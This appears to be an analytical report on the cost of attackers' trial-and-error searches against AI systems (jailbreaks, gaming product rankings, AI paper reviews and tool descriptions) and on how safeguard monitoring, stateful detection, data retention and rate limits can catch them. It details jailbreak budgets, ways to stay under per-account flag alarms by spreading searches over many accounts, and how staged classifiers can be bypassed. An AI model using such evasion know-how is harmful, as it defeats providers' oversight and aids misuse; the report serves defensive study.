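Threat reports from developers cover more attackers in less detail. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), government-linked groups mostly use a simple approach, telling Gemini that it is a security expert or that they are doing legitimate research. One piece of phone malware contains a fixed prompt of this kind, so any trial and error happened before the malware spread. Google disables the accounts it catches, but its descriptions of these groups omit how often the approach failed.

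Sending a model many similar prompts isn't always an attempt to steer it. In Google's report, the group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test attack code, not to find a wording that the model would accept.

The jailbreak with the largest political consequences is among the least documented. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access altogether.

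Anthropic described the problem as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. The government stressed that its source was highly credible. CNAS does not give the number of attempts, and as of June 26 it considered the severity unresolved.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 using a fixed list, but a UK AI Security Institute test of the same model is more informative about effort. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The two kinds of test also gave contrasting results for GPT-5.5.

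CNAS wants the government to grade future jailbreaks on four points: how many kinds of request they work for, whether they still work in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous their output is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce them. The list leaves out how many attempts it took to find the jailbreak, which would help in estimating how soon someone else will find it.

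## The four budgets side by side

Almost nobody counts failed attempts outside experiments, so a comparison of the four budgets has to rest on controlled studies. The table lists one to three searches from each setting. "Operator" means whoever runs the system the attacker wants to steer, such as a chatbot company, a shop or a conference.

| Study and goal | Target calls | Other calls | Dollars | Size of the shift | What counted as success | Does the operator see the search? | Can the attacker reuse the result? |
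|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: one forbidden answer from GPT-5 | 8.5 per success | About as many helper calls | Not reported | 85% of requests answered within 20 calls | Top harm score from a judge model | Yes | Not tested |
| FAR.AI: universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, random search | At least 630 per find | Judge calls, number not reported | $58 per find | At least 75% of requests in a domain answered | Passing that 75% mark | Yes | Yes, until the provider fixes the weakness |
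| UK AI Security Institute: universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, expert work | Not reported | Not reported | About $600 of labor | Every malicious cyber request supplied was answered | A universal jailbreak | Yes | Yes, until the provider fixes the weakness |
| Nimase and colleagues: better product rank with Llama 3.1 8B | 74 per product | Helper calls, number not reported | A few cents | 1.6 places in a list of ten | First place, reached by 24% | Only if the seller tests on the live system | Yes, for similar questions |
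| Yang and colleagues: higher review score from three models | At most 27 per paper | Up to 32 judge calls, plus editing | Not reported | 1.21 points out of 10 | A gain of one point, reached by 75% | Not if the author practices elsewhere | For one paper, partly with other reviewers |
| Faghih and colleagues: more use of a tool by GPT-4.1, one copied sentence | None | None | Almost nothing | 7.5 times the use of an identical rival | A correct call to the tool | No | Yes, by every agent that lists the tool |
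| Dai and colleagues: planted tool chosen, practice on a stand-in | None | Up to 3,000 stand-in calls | About $1.20 | Chosen 82% of the time, against just under half by chance | The agent picks the planted tool | No | Yes, by every agent that lists the tool |

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on at least 8 requests in each of five domains, or at least 40,000 attempts, and found 63 universal jailbreaks. Dividing the attempts by the jailbreaks gives the minimum of about 630. The $600 figure is based on an assumed six hours of expert work at $100 an hour.

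### Why the budgets differ

Feedback explains much of the difference between the budgets. FAR.AI's random search ignored refusals and needed hundreds of attempts per find. The review loop needed at most 27 reviews, while Kaneko's search, which used only the scores, took 2,048. Yang and colleagues' program extracts recurring complaints from each set of reviews, along with how common and severe they are. It also keeps a history so it can avoid edits that have already backfired.

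The number of calls needed also depends on the goal. Getting one forbidden answer from GPT-5 took 8.5 calls, while finding a jailbreak that works across a domain took at least 630 on Grok 4.5, the least secure of the four models FAR.AI ranked. Some goals are probably out of reach at any budget, since the gains from rewriting papers leveled off when their experiments had gaps.

Jailbreakers also face defenses built specifically to stop them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. It adds that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that has an existing defense. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks available online in about fifteen minutes of searching, so Grok 4.5 was cheap to break partly because its developer hadn't put defenses in place.

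Deciding what a defense should block is harder when an agent is choosing a tool than when a user asks for a weapon. A model can refuse the request for a weapon, but it has to read tool descriptions and give them some weight. The Model Context Protocol itself recommends putting usage examples in descriptions. Faghih and colleagues found that adding examples made GPT-4.1 use a tool 1.13 times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and Qwen2.5-7B 1.6 times as often.

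Where the calls are made depends on whether another model can stand in for the target. Tool makers and authors can practice on a substitute and keep much of the gain. A jailbreaker can practice wordings on an open model, but it lacks the provider's private filters, so at least some of the testing has to happen on the target.

### When the effort pays

For an attacker who cares only about the expected gain, the effort pays when

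v · p · n > C + q · L

Here v is the value of one successful use, p is the chance that the text works, and n is the number of uses. On the other side, C is the cost of the calls, q is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if the attacker is caught, such as a closed account or a delisted product. They pay C even if the search fails.

For a single forbidden answer, C is tiny. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, 8.5 calls, each reading 1,000 tokens and writing 1,000, would cost about 41 cents, though a newer model may well need more calls than GPT-5 did. A 1% chance of losing a $100 account would add an expected cost of $1, so the risk of being caught can easily outweigh the API bill.

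Finding a universal jailbreak took 630 attempts, enough to produce about 75 separate answers at 8.5 calls each. The universal jailbreak therefore saves calls only for someone with more than about 75 questions. This threshold is rough because the two call counts come from different models.

### An author with one paper

Using all 27 reviews in the loop would cost an author $5.40, assuming $0.20 per review. We can replace the $0.20 with a figure based on current prices and a realistic paper length.

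The median paper in the study had 18 pages. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, a page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, and the model also receives an image of each page. Anthropic caps an image at 1,568 or 4,784 tokens, depending on the model, so an 18-page paper could take up to about 140,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives 125,000 tokens as an example for a research-paper PDF, which is cautious enough to use here.

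Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The remaining token counts in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Number | Tokens read each | Tokens written each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 27 | 125,000 | 2,000 | $7.29 |
| Judge calls | 32 | 5,000 | 500 | $0.48 |
| Rounds of planning and editing | 8 | 100,000 | 12,000 | $2.56 |
| Total | | | | $10.33 |

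The full search therefore costs about $10, nearly twice the first estimate. If 75% of papers still gained a point, each success would cost about $14, but the study tested older models and the rate for Sonnet 5.5 is unknown. The same tokens would cost four times as much with GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that reasons at length before answering would also write more tokens than the table's estimate.

Either of two Anthropic discounts would roughly halve the cost of the reviews. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, and a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored for reuse. The second discount applies here because the reviewer reads each draft three times.

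The author uses the result once, so n is 1. A higher AI score may not change the decision. But even if the loop turned a rejection into an acceptance only once in 50 tries, the calls would be worth buying for an author who values acceptance at more than about $520, as many researchers surely do.

The expected penalty for being caught is probably small, since Yang and colleagues say these edits violate no current conference policy. It would be larger if the program had inflated the paper's claims. An hour of the author's time spent checking for that would probably be worth more than all the calls cost.

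### A seller with many readers

A seller can spread the cost of one tree search over thousands of shoppers. Suppose the seller runs the tree search from the product study against a live assistant that searches the web. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. If GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, reads 8,000 tokens of results and writes a 500-token answer, each ranking costs about 3.1 cents. The average tree search uses 74 rankings and so costs $2.29. Helper calls and ten more rankings to check the winning text bring the total to about $3.

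Now suppose first place is worth an extra cent per reading, or one additional sale with a $10 profit for every 1,000 readings. The study moved 24% of products into first place, so the expected gain is 0.24 cents per reading and the search pays for itself after 1,250 readings. (This ignores smaller improvements in rank, which may also be worth something.)

The risk of a penalty raises the break-even point far more than a higher price per call does. If the seller faces a 5% chance of a delisting that would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $100 and the break-even point rises from 1,250 readings to about 43,000. Doubling the price of every call would raise it only to 2,500.

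The seller also has a cheaper alternative to the search, a single rewrite that combines several styles. It needed only one helper call and moved 22% of products into first place, two percentage points fewer than the search. Those two points are worth 0.02 cents per reading, so the search's $3 cost takes about 15,000 readings to recover. That estimate may be optimistic, because the difference in average rank gain between the two methods was not statistically significant.

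These readings have to come from shoppers with similar questions. Time may be a larger obstacle than money. At two rankings per draft, 74 rankings cover about 37 drafts. If the site picks up one new draft a day, that would take more than five weeks.

### Why dollar figures age faster than call counts

The price of a call can fall quickly even if the number of calls needed stays the same. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

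Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology push the price down. They caution that the numbers aren't exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

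For example, the best-of-N run against GPT-4o cost $9 in 2024, with up to 100 tries per request. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two years, a run against an equally capable and equally vulnerable model would cost about 5 cents but still take up to 100 tries per request.

Attacks on the newest models get cheaper much more slowly, because developers tend to replace a flagship with a better one at a similar price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI made the same 20% cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

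Target calls may therefore become expensive relative to a search's other calls. The author's $10.33 bill included $7.29 for reviews and $3.04 for editing and judging. Suppose the conference moves to a better reviewer at the same price, while the author keeps using helpers of the same quality. A year later the reviews would still cost $7.29, but a 13-fold fall in price would cut the rest to about 23 cents. This gives attackers a growing reason to do more of the work with helpers and stand-ins, where the target's operator can't see it.

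Call counts also go out of date when a model's defenses change. Fixed jailbreak templates that nearly always worked on GPT-4o usually failed on GPT-5. A call count therefore applies only to the model it was measured on, and a dollar figure also needs a date.

### Comparisons that don't work

A broken safeguard, a one-point gain in review score and a sevenfold gain in tool usage can't be compared on one scale, so the table doesn't show that tools are easier to steer than reviewers. A safeguard either holds or fails on a given request, while the value of a review point depends on how close the paper is to acceptance.

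Ratios of tool use depend heavily on the competing tools. With two identical tools, an even split would give each one half of the uses. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the unedited one, which gives the edited tool 88% of the uses, less than double its even share. In a market of five equally popular tools, no edit could raise one tool's share more than fivefold. The ratio for o4-mini isn't finite because it never used the unedited tool.

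The amount of work per call also differs between settings. The 27 reviews in the author's example use more than 50 times as many tokens as 74 rankings of the size used in the product study. The studies also tested models of very different ages, from Llama 3.1 8B to Grok 4.5, so a low call count may reflect a weak model rather than an easy task.

The dollar figures measure different things, so they don't solve this problem. The $1.20 for a tool description is an estimate of computing costs, and the $600 for GPT-5.5 is an estimate of labor costs. FAR.AI's $58 is the average API bill for someone who already has its tools.

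Comparisons within one study are much safer because the model and the definition of success stay fixed. We can therefore learn from comparing a single rewrite with a tree search, but not from ranking the four settings by calls per success.

The break-even condition also does not account for harm to others, because v is only the attacker's gain. A seller may earn thousands of dollars from a better rank, while someone who asks about explosives out of curiosity gains almost nothing from an answer that could help another person kill people.

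## What monitoring can see at these budgets

An attacker's risk of being caught depends on who can see the search and how much of it they see at once. An operator can judge each request and reply in isolation, keep a running count for each account, or pool traffic from many accounts to look for related activity. Microsoft says its monitoring of Azure OpenAI accounts scores customers' usage partly on how often and how severely their content triggers its filters.

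The table shows what the searches from the earlier experiments would leave behind if someone ran them on a live service.

| Search | Trace in one exchange | Trace across one account |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by random variation | Garbled text, a refusal or a flag | Dozens to thousands of near-duplicate requests |
| Jailbreak by helper rewriting | A refusal or a flag | A few differently worded requests on one subject |
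| Better product rank | An ordinary shopping question | The same question about 74 times |
| Higher review score | An ordinary request for a review | Up to 27 reviews of nine versions of one paper |
| Tool description tuned on a stand-in | None | None |

Only the jailbreaks involve content a safeguard would flag. The 74 shopping questions look like a marketing team tracking its brand, and the 27 reviews look like what they are, an author revising a paper. A provider could easily notice the repetition, since it already recognizes repeated text when it discounts stored input, but neither search breaks an obvious rule that would give it a reason to flag them.

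### Screening one exchange at a time

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic screens single exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper improves on an earlier system of classifiers, which are models trained on examples based on written rules to recognize harmful text.

The new system works in two stages. A probe, which is a very small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes, checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The second classifier reads the request and the reply together because a reply full of code words may seem harmless without the request that set up the code.

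The team ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the full system marked 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

Screening in stages is cheap because the expensive classifier rarely runs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the formula

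total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. Their illustrative figures put a probe at 0.1% of the main model's computation and a large classifier at 25%. With f at 5.5%, the total is about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the large classifier on everything. Anthropic puts the real system's added computation at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation. The weakness of this design is that an attack that fools the cheap stage never reaches the strong one.

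Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall seems to have come before the new design, because a version of the older system that Cunningham and Wei's team tested refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The 0.05% counts every refused query, and some may have been harmful, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the system and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The paper defines this as an attack that gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight, so the paper reports no universal jailbreak, though six out of eight would meet FAR.AI's 75% mark.

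Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't establish that the new system is the most robust the team tested, though the evidence that it costs less is stronger. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were equally weak, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks cost only about $330 against Anthropic's safeguards and $210 against OpenAI's. The searches took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, respectively, on accounts exempt from bans and raised many flags, so the Institute recommends batch-level monitoring.

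### Counting flags on one account

The simplest batch-level monitoring counts each account's flags and raises an alarm when there are too many. But honest users get flags too. If 0.05% of their calls are flagged, a user who makes 1,000 calls a day, such as a small business running an automated process, should expect 0.5 flags a day.

Suppose the provider sets the alarm at five flags in a day. If flags are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. The chance of five or more is

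1 − e^(−0.5) · (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2! + 0.5³/3! + 0.5⁴/4!) ≈ 0.000172

About 172 in a million such users would set off the alarm each day. A provider could have people review 172 accounts a day, but it should not close them automatically, because if ten real attackers also set off the alarm that day, about 95% of the alarms would be false.

Real flags probably aren't independent, because some users, such as toxicologists, will get more of them than others. If a tenth of the users get all the flags, those users average five a day, and 56% of them, or about 56,000 honest users, set off the alarm each day, even though the overall flag rate is the same. Software that resends refused requests has a similar effect. If every flag came in a burst of five, about 95,000 users a day would set off the alarm.

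The second column below assumes that one in ten of an attacker's calls raises a flag, which is 200 times the rate for honest use. The last column gives the flag rate at which a search of the given length would average five flags.

| Calls in one day | Average flags at a 10% rate | Rate that averages five flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

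At a 10% flag rate, a 20-call search has only about a 4% chance of reaching five flags. A search of 10,000 calls, the longest that Hughes and colleagues ran per request, would average five flags even if its messages were flagged no more often than ordinary traffic. A search that long can't realistically avoid triggering the alarm if it runs on a single account in a single day.

An honest customer who makes 10,000 calls a day can't either, which suggests comparing flags with the number of calls. An honest account with 20 calls should average only 0.01 flags, so two would be very unusual. If flags were independent, an alarm at two flags in 20 calls would catch about 61% of the short searches above and only about 50 of a million honest users.

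But the independence assumption is badly wrong, because a person who gets a surprising refusal will often rephrase the question. About 1% of honest users would get at least one flag in 20 calls. If half of those rephrased and got a second flag, the alarm would go off for about 5,000 honest users per million instead of 50. A short jailbreak search is hard to detect mainly because its first steps are the same as an honest user's response to a mistaken refusal.

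An alarm can also come too late. The method from He and colleagues averaged about seven calls per request on GPT-5, and closing an account afterward doesn't take back the answer. Alarms are more useful against somebody who needs dozens of answers, since each request risks another flag.

All of this assumes that failed attempts raise flags, which isn't always true. Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters blocked hardly any of FAR.AI's unaltered requests outside biology. Where there is no filter, a failed attempt ends in the model's own refusal, so the provider has to count refusals instead. Refusals are presumably a weaker signal, because models also refuse many requests that aren't dangerous.

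### Memory across accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can run a long search without triggering an account-level alarm. At a 10% flag rate, 10,000 calls raise about 1,000 flags, so an attacker who allowed four flags per account would need about 250 accounts. The provider can counter this by comparing requests across accounts.

This idea comes from work on image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, a black-box attacker changes the picture slightly, checks the label and repeats, which produces a long run of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such runs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that these defenses store a compact record of every query, and reject a new query or ban the account if the query is too similar to an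 earlier one. One such defense cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

That defense was *Blacklight* (2020), which criticized the 2019 system for detecting only a small proportion of an attack's queries. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue. The 2019 paper had also introduced a general strategy for attacking defenses with memory, so the field did not regard such defenses as a complete solution.

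Text is harder to compare than pictures because two requests can have the same purpose and hardly a word in common, whereas slightly altered copies of a picture match almost pixel for pixel. Different honest users also often send the same requests, for example when a class gets the same homework.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a text monitor with memory, designed to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking pieces and give each piece to a different account. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. Once a group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious of it together and decides whether it belongs to an attack. This second reading is rare, so about 99% of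 traffic has almost no added delay.

In a simulated stream with 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, meaning it refused at least one harmful request in each. It also refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations. A monitor without memory caught 55% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. At a more sensitive setting, the monitor with memory caught 85.0% of attacks and refused something in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch the same share of attacks, the monitor without memory would have refused something in 9.01% of benign conversations.

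Memory clearly helps in these tests. The monitor did even better when there were only ten benign conversations per harmful one, catching 81% to 87% of attacks. This suggests it would do worse on real services, where attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

A false-alarm rate of 1.47% per conversation is similar to Anthropic's 0.05% per query when conversations have about 30 queries. At Anthropic's rate, a conversation of that length has about a 1.5% chance of at least one refusal. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) raises the same issue for benign sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, which give a monitor many chances to raise a false alert. In that paper's red-team data, attackers succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviors. The monitor caught most of the successful attacks, but it missed at least one for 16 of the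 behaviors.

In the test most relevant to trial and error, six red-teamers who could see the inner workings of Brown and colleagues' monitor attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor was useful against ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided attacks, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but extra length within a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

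The search itself exposed the attackers. A search of seven calls leaves much less evidence, so memory should help least against the jailbreaks that take the fewest calls to find. It may be better at catching reuse, because every use of a universal jailbreak adds another similar request to the provider's records. The same happens when a published jailbreak spreads among strangers.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping similar queries cut the success of two standard automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Grouping did not stop versions of the searches adapted to the defense, and it raised the share of benign traffic blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had similarly found that a monitor with memory sometimes caught harmful tasks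 that attackers split into parts, but often missed them.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what a user has obtained instead of what the user asked for. Its detector keeps a checklist for each user ID and ticks off the components of a harmful project, such as the parts of a phishing kit, as models produce them in any session. Repeats add nothing to the checklist, and a hundred failed attempts at one answer would leave no mark on it. Magnet is therefore poor at detecting a search but suitable for measuring what the searcher gained, as long as the person uses only one account.

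### Records that providers promise not to keep

A provider can compare requests over time only if it keeps them, and some customers' contracts forbid this. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. Companies that handle health or financial records often need such terms.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that the safety systems compatible with zero retention judged each interaction individually. OpenAI could learn that a request had tripped a safeguard, but those systems couldn't compare that request with the fifty before it.

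Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of retention for the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform that offers them, because some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, which keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns in the records and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the content even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

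The two policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic is phasing in its own option for customers to hold the monitoring data, starting in fall 2026. Until then, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications, though Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen that traffic.

Customer-held records should let a provider see a long search by one customer. A search spread over several customers seems harder to link if each one's text stays on separate infrastructure. A 30-day log also can't show all of a three-month search.

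Customers need approval for zero retention, so an anonymous attacker can't get it just by signing up. The larger gap may be in the customers' own products. Suppose 10,000 people each make 100 calls a day through an app that a company built on a provider's model. The provider sees one account with a million calls a day, about 500 of them innocent calls that get flagged. One user's 20-call search would add about two flags. Unless the company tells the provider which user sent each request, only the company can count flags per user. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, but a small company may have no monitoring at all.

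### Text planted for somebody else's model

Isak and Dressman distinguish attacks that take something out of a system from attacks that put something in. What a jailbreaker takes out accumulates where the provider can't look. When an attacker puts something in, such as flawed code in a shared project, a reviewer can read all of it in one place. Their distinction also covers product listings, submitted papers and tool descriptions, which all put something in. The trial and error behind the text may be invisible, but the text has to be public, or at least reach the operator, to have any effect.

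The model's provider is badly placed to catch such text. When a shopping assistant reads a manipulated listing, the provider sees an ordinary question from an honest shopper, with the listing somewhere in the material the assistant retrieved. If the listing were flagged, a system that counts flags by account would add it to the record of the shopper, since the seller might not even have an account. The summary buttons that Microsoft's researchers found could also lead to flags against the wrong person.

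Pooling data across accounts might help a little. If the same odd passage appeared in a thousand unrelated shoppers' conversations, the provider could reasonably suspect the page it came from. But text from popular, legitimate pages also appears in many conversations, so someone would still have to judge the passage.

Operators can make that judgment when the text is published or when a model reads it. The shop, conference or tool registry knows who submitted a text and can check it once, before anyone relies on it. It has time to run the detectors for manipulated listings and to ask the seller for evidence. The agent's software can check the text again when fetching it, and this is the only possible check on web pages that no shop or registry controls. The software can also remove hidden comments, which stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

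A shop or registry that keeps old versions can sometimes also detect the trial and error itself. A seller who tests drafts on the live site would leave dozens of versions of a single listing. Many honest sellers also test their wording, so a long edit history justifies checking the listing but doesn't prove manipulation. If the seller tested the drafts on a private model instead, the history would contain only one edit.

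## What rate limits and access rules can do

A rate limit slows a search even if nobody notices it. An operator that limits each account to ten shopping questions a day doesn't have to decide whether the same question asked 74 times is suspicious. The hard part is setting a limit that slows the searcher without restricting ordinary customers.

### What the providers limit now

OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* both describe caps on requests per minute, tokens per minute and monthly spending. Google also caps requests per day, but shows the numbers only to the account holder. The request figures below are for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Claude Fable 5.2. The Google rows date from July 2026.

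| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Requests per minute | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | 5,000 | $500 a month |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | 10,000 | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | 15,000 | $200,000 a month |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | 4,000 | $500 a month |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | 10,000 | $1,000 a month |
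| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | 13,000 | $200,000 a month |
| Google Tier 1 | A linked billing account | Not public | $250 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | Not public | $2,000 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | Not public | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

All three companies give abuse as one reason for their limits, but the details suggest that the limits are mostly for managing capacity. OpenAI's example of abuse is somebody flooding the service to overload it, which has little to do with looking for a wording that gets past a safeguard. Customers get higher limits mainly by paying more and using the service more. Anthropic starts some new accounts below its standard limits to prevent fraud, then raises their limits automatically as they build a history. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict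 how quickly usage may grow, which prevents sudden bursts, but someone can still search at a steady rate.

None of the published tier rules asks for proof of identity, though OpenAI notes that some models have access requirements of their own.

The per-minute caps are far too high to stop trial and error. At 4,000 requests a minute, the UK AI Security Institute's automated search, which made 660,000 calls, would take 165 minutes. Token limits are tighter. If each call uses 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a Start customer can make 100 calls a minute to Fable 5.2, and the search would take between four and five days.

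Spending caps can be tighter still, but they limit long searches only when the calls are expensive. Such a call costs 4.8 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, so the Start tier's cap of $500 a month pays for about 10,400 calls. At that rate the search would take more than five years, though it would fit into a single month in the Scale tier. The real search cost only about $330 in total, or a twentieth of a cent per call, which is within the Start tier's cap for one month. A twentieth of a cent buys about 60 input tokens from Fable 5.2, so the same search would probably cost much more there.

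### How many days a search takes

A daily cap on calls is easier to analyze:

days needed = calls ÷ (daily cap × accounts)

The table assumes a cap of 1,000 calls a day and uses the budgets from earlier experiments.

| Search | Target calls | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer, at the cap used for GPT-5 | 20 | Under a day | Under a day |
| Higher review score, full loop | 27 | Under a day | Under a day |
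| Better product rank, average tree search | 74 | Under a day | Under a day |
| Higher review score, using scores alone | 2,048 | 2 days | Under a day |
| Longest random-variation run on one request | 10,000 | 10 days | Under a day |
| FAR.AI's full test of one model, 1,500 combinations | At least 60,000 | 60 days | Under a day |
| Automated search for a universal jailbreak | 660,000 | 660 days | 6.6 days |
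| Tool description tuned on a stand-in | 0 | No effect | No effect |

The cap doesn't affect the search that needs the fewest calls in any of the four settings or, if the simple retry formula holds, most attacks on a current flagship. Gray Swan's one-attempt break rate for GPT-6.2 Astra implied that an attacker would need 164 attempts for a 90% chance of getting help with chemical weapons. Even at six calls per attempt, that is 984 calls, just within one day's allowance.

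A cap low enough to slow the short searches would also make the model nearly useless. To stretch 20 calls over a month, a provider would have to allow less than one call a day. Consumer apps have come closer to this than developer accounts. According to The Decoder's *Google reveals Gemini AI pricing and usage limits*, the Gemini app once allowed 5, 100 or 500 requests a day to its strongest model at the time, depending on the plan. An author would have needed six days to get 27 reviews on the free plan and less than a day on the middle plan.

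A daily cap on calls can limit only searches that take thousands of calls and come from few accounts, mostly automated hunts for universal jailbreaks and blind retrying of difficult requests. These are worth slowing because a universal jailbreak is the most dangerous item on the list, but a small business running one automated process might also need 1,000 calls a day.

### More accounts

Rearranging the formula gives the number of accounts an attacker needs to finish by a deadline. An attacker would need 22 accounts to make 660,000 calls within 30 days under the cap of 1,000 calls per account per day.

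Some organizations have had far more than that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. They made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, less than one day's allowance under our cap. Use per account varied considerably, and Moonshot averaged at least 3,400, making over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts.

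One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Even with a cap of one call a day per account, a network that size could finish a 660,000-call search within 33 days.

Other rules had failed too. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, and OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reports.

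These were companies with large budgets, and most of what they asked for was harmless in itself, such as help with code. A lone jailbreaker probably can't run 20,000 accounts, and accounts that keep sending forbidden requests should attract attention sooner. But a small group could run 22 accounts. At OpenAI's lowest paid tier, they would cost $110 in credit, which the attacker can spend on the search. Google's waiting periods are a slightly bigger obstacle because money can't shorten them, but an attacker can open all the accounts on the same day and wait once.

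The cost of an account matters more than the cap. If each usable account cost an attacker $100, 22 of them would cost $2,200, several times the $330 the search cost in API fees. A 20-call search would still need only one account, for $100.

### Limits that depend on behavior

A flat cap treats every caller alike. The alternatives in the table are more selective.

| Rule | Whom it slows | Whom it burdens |
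|---|---|---|
| Flat daily cap | Long searches on few accounts | Businesses with heavy honest use |
| Cap that tightens after flags | Jailbreakers whose attempts often trip a filter | Toxicologists, security staff, software that resends refused requests |
| Identity check for risky subjects | Jailbreakers who need many accounts or fear being traced | Students, independent researchers, anyone who needs anonymity |
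| Coarser or delayed feedback | Sellers, authors and tool makers who adapt over many rounds | Honest people trying to improve the same texts |
| Limit on repeat reviews of one paper | Authors practicing on the conference's own reviewer | Authors making real revisions |
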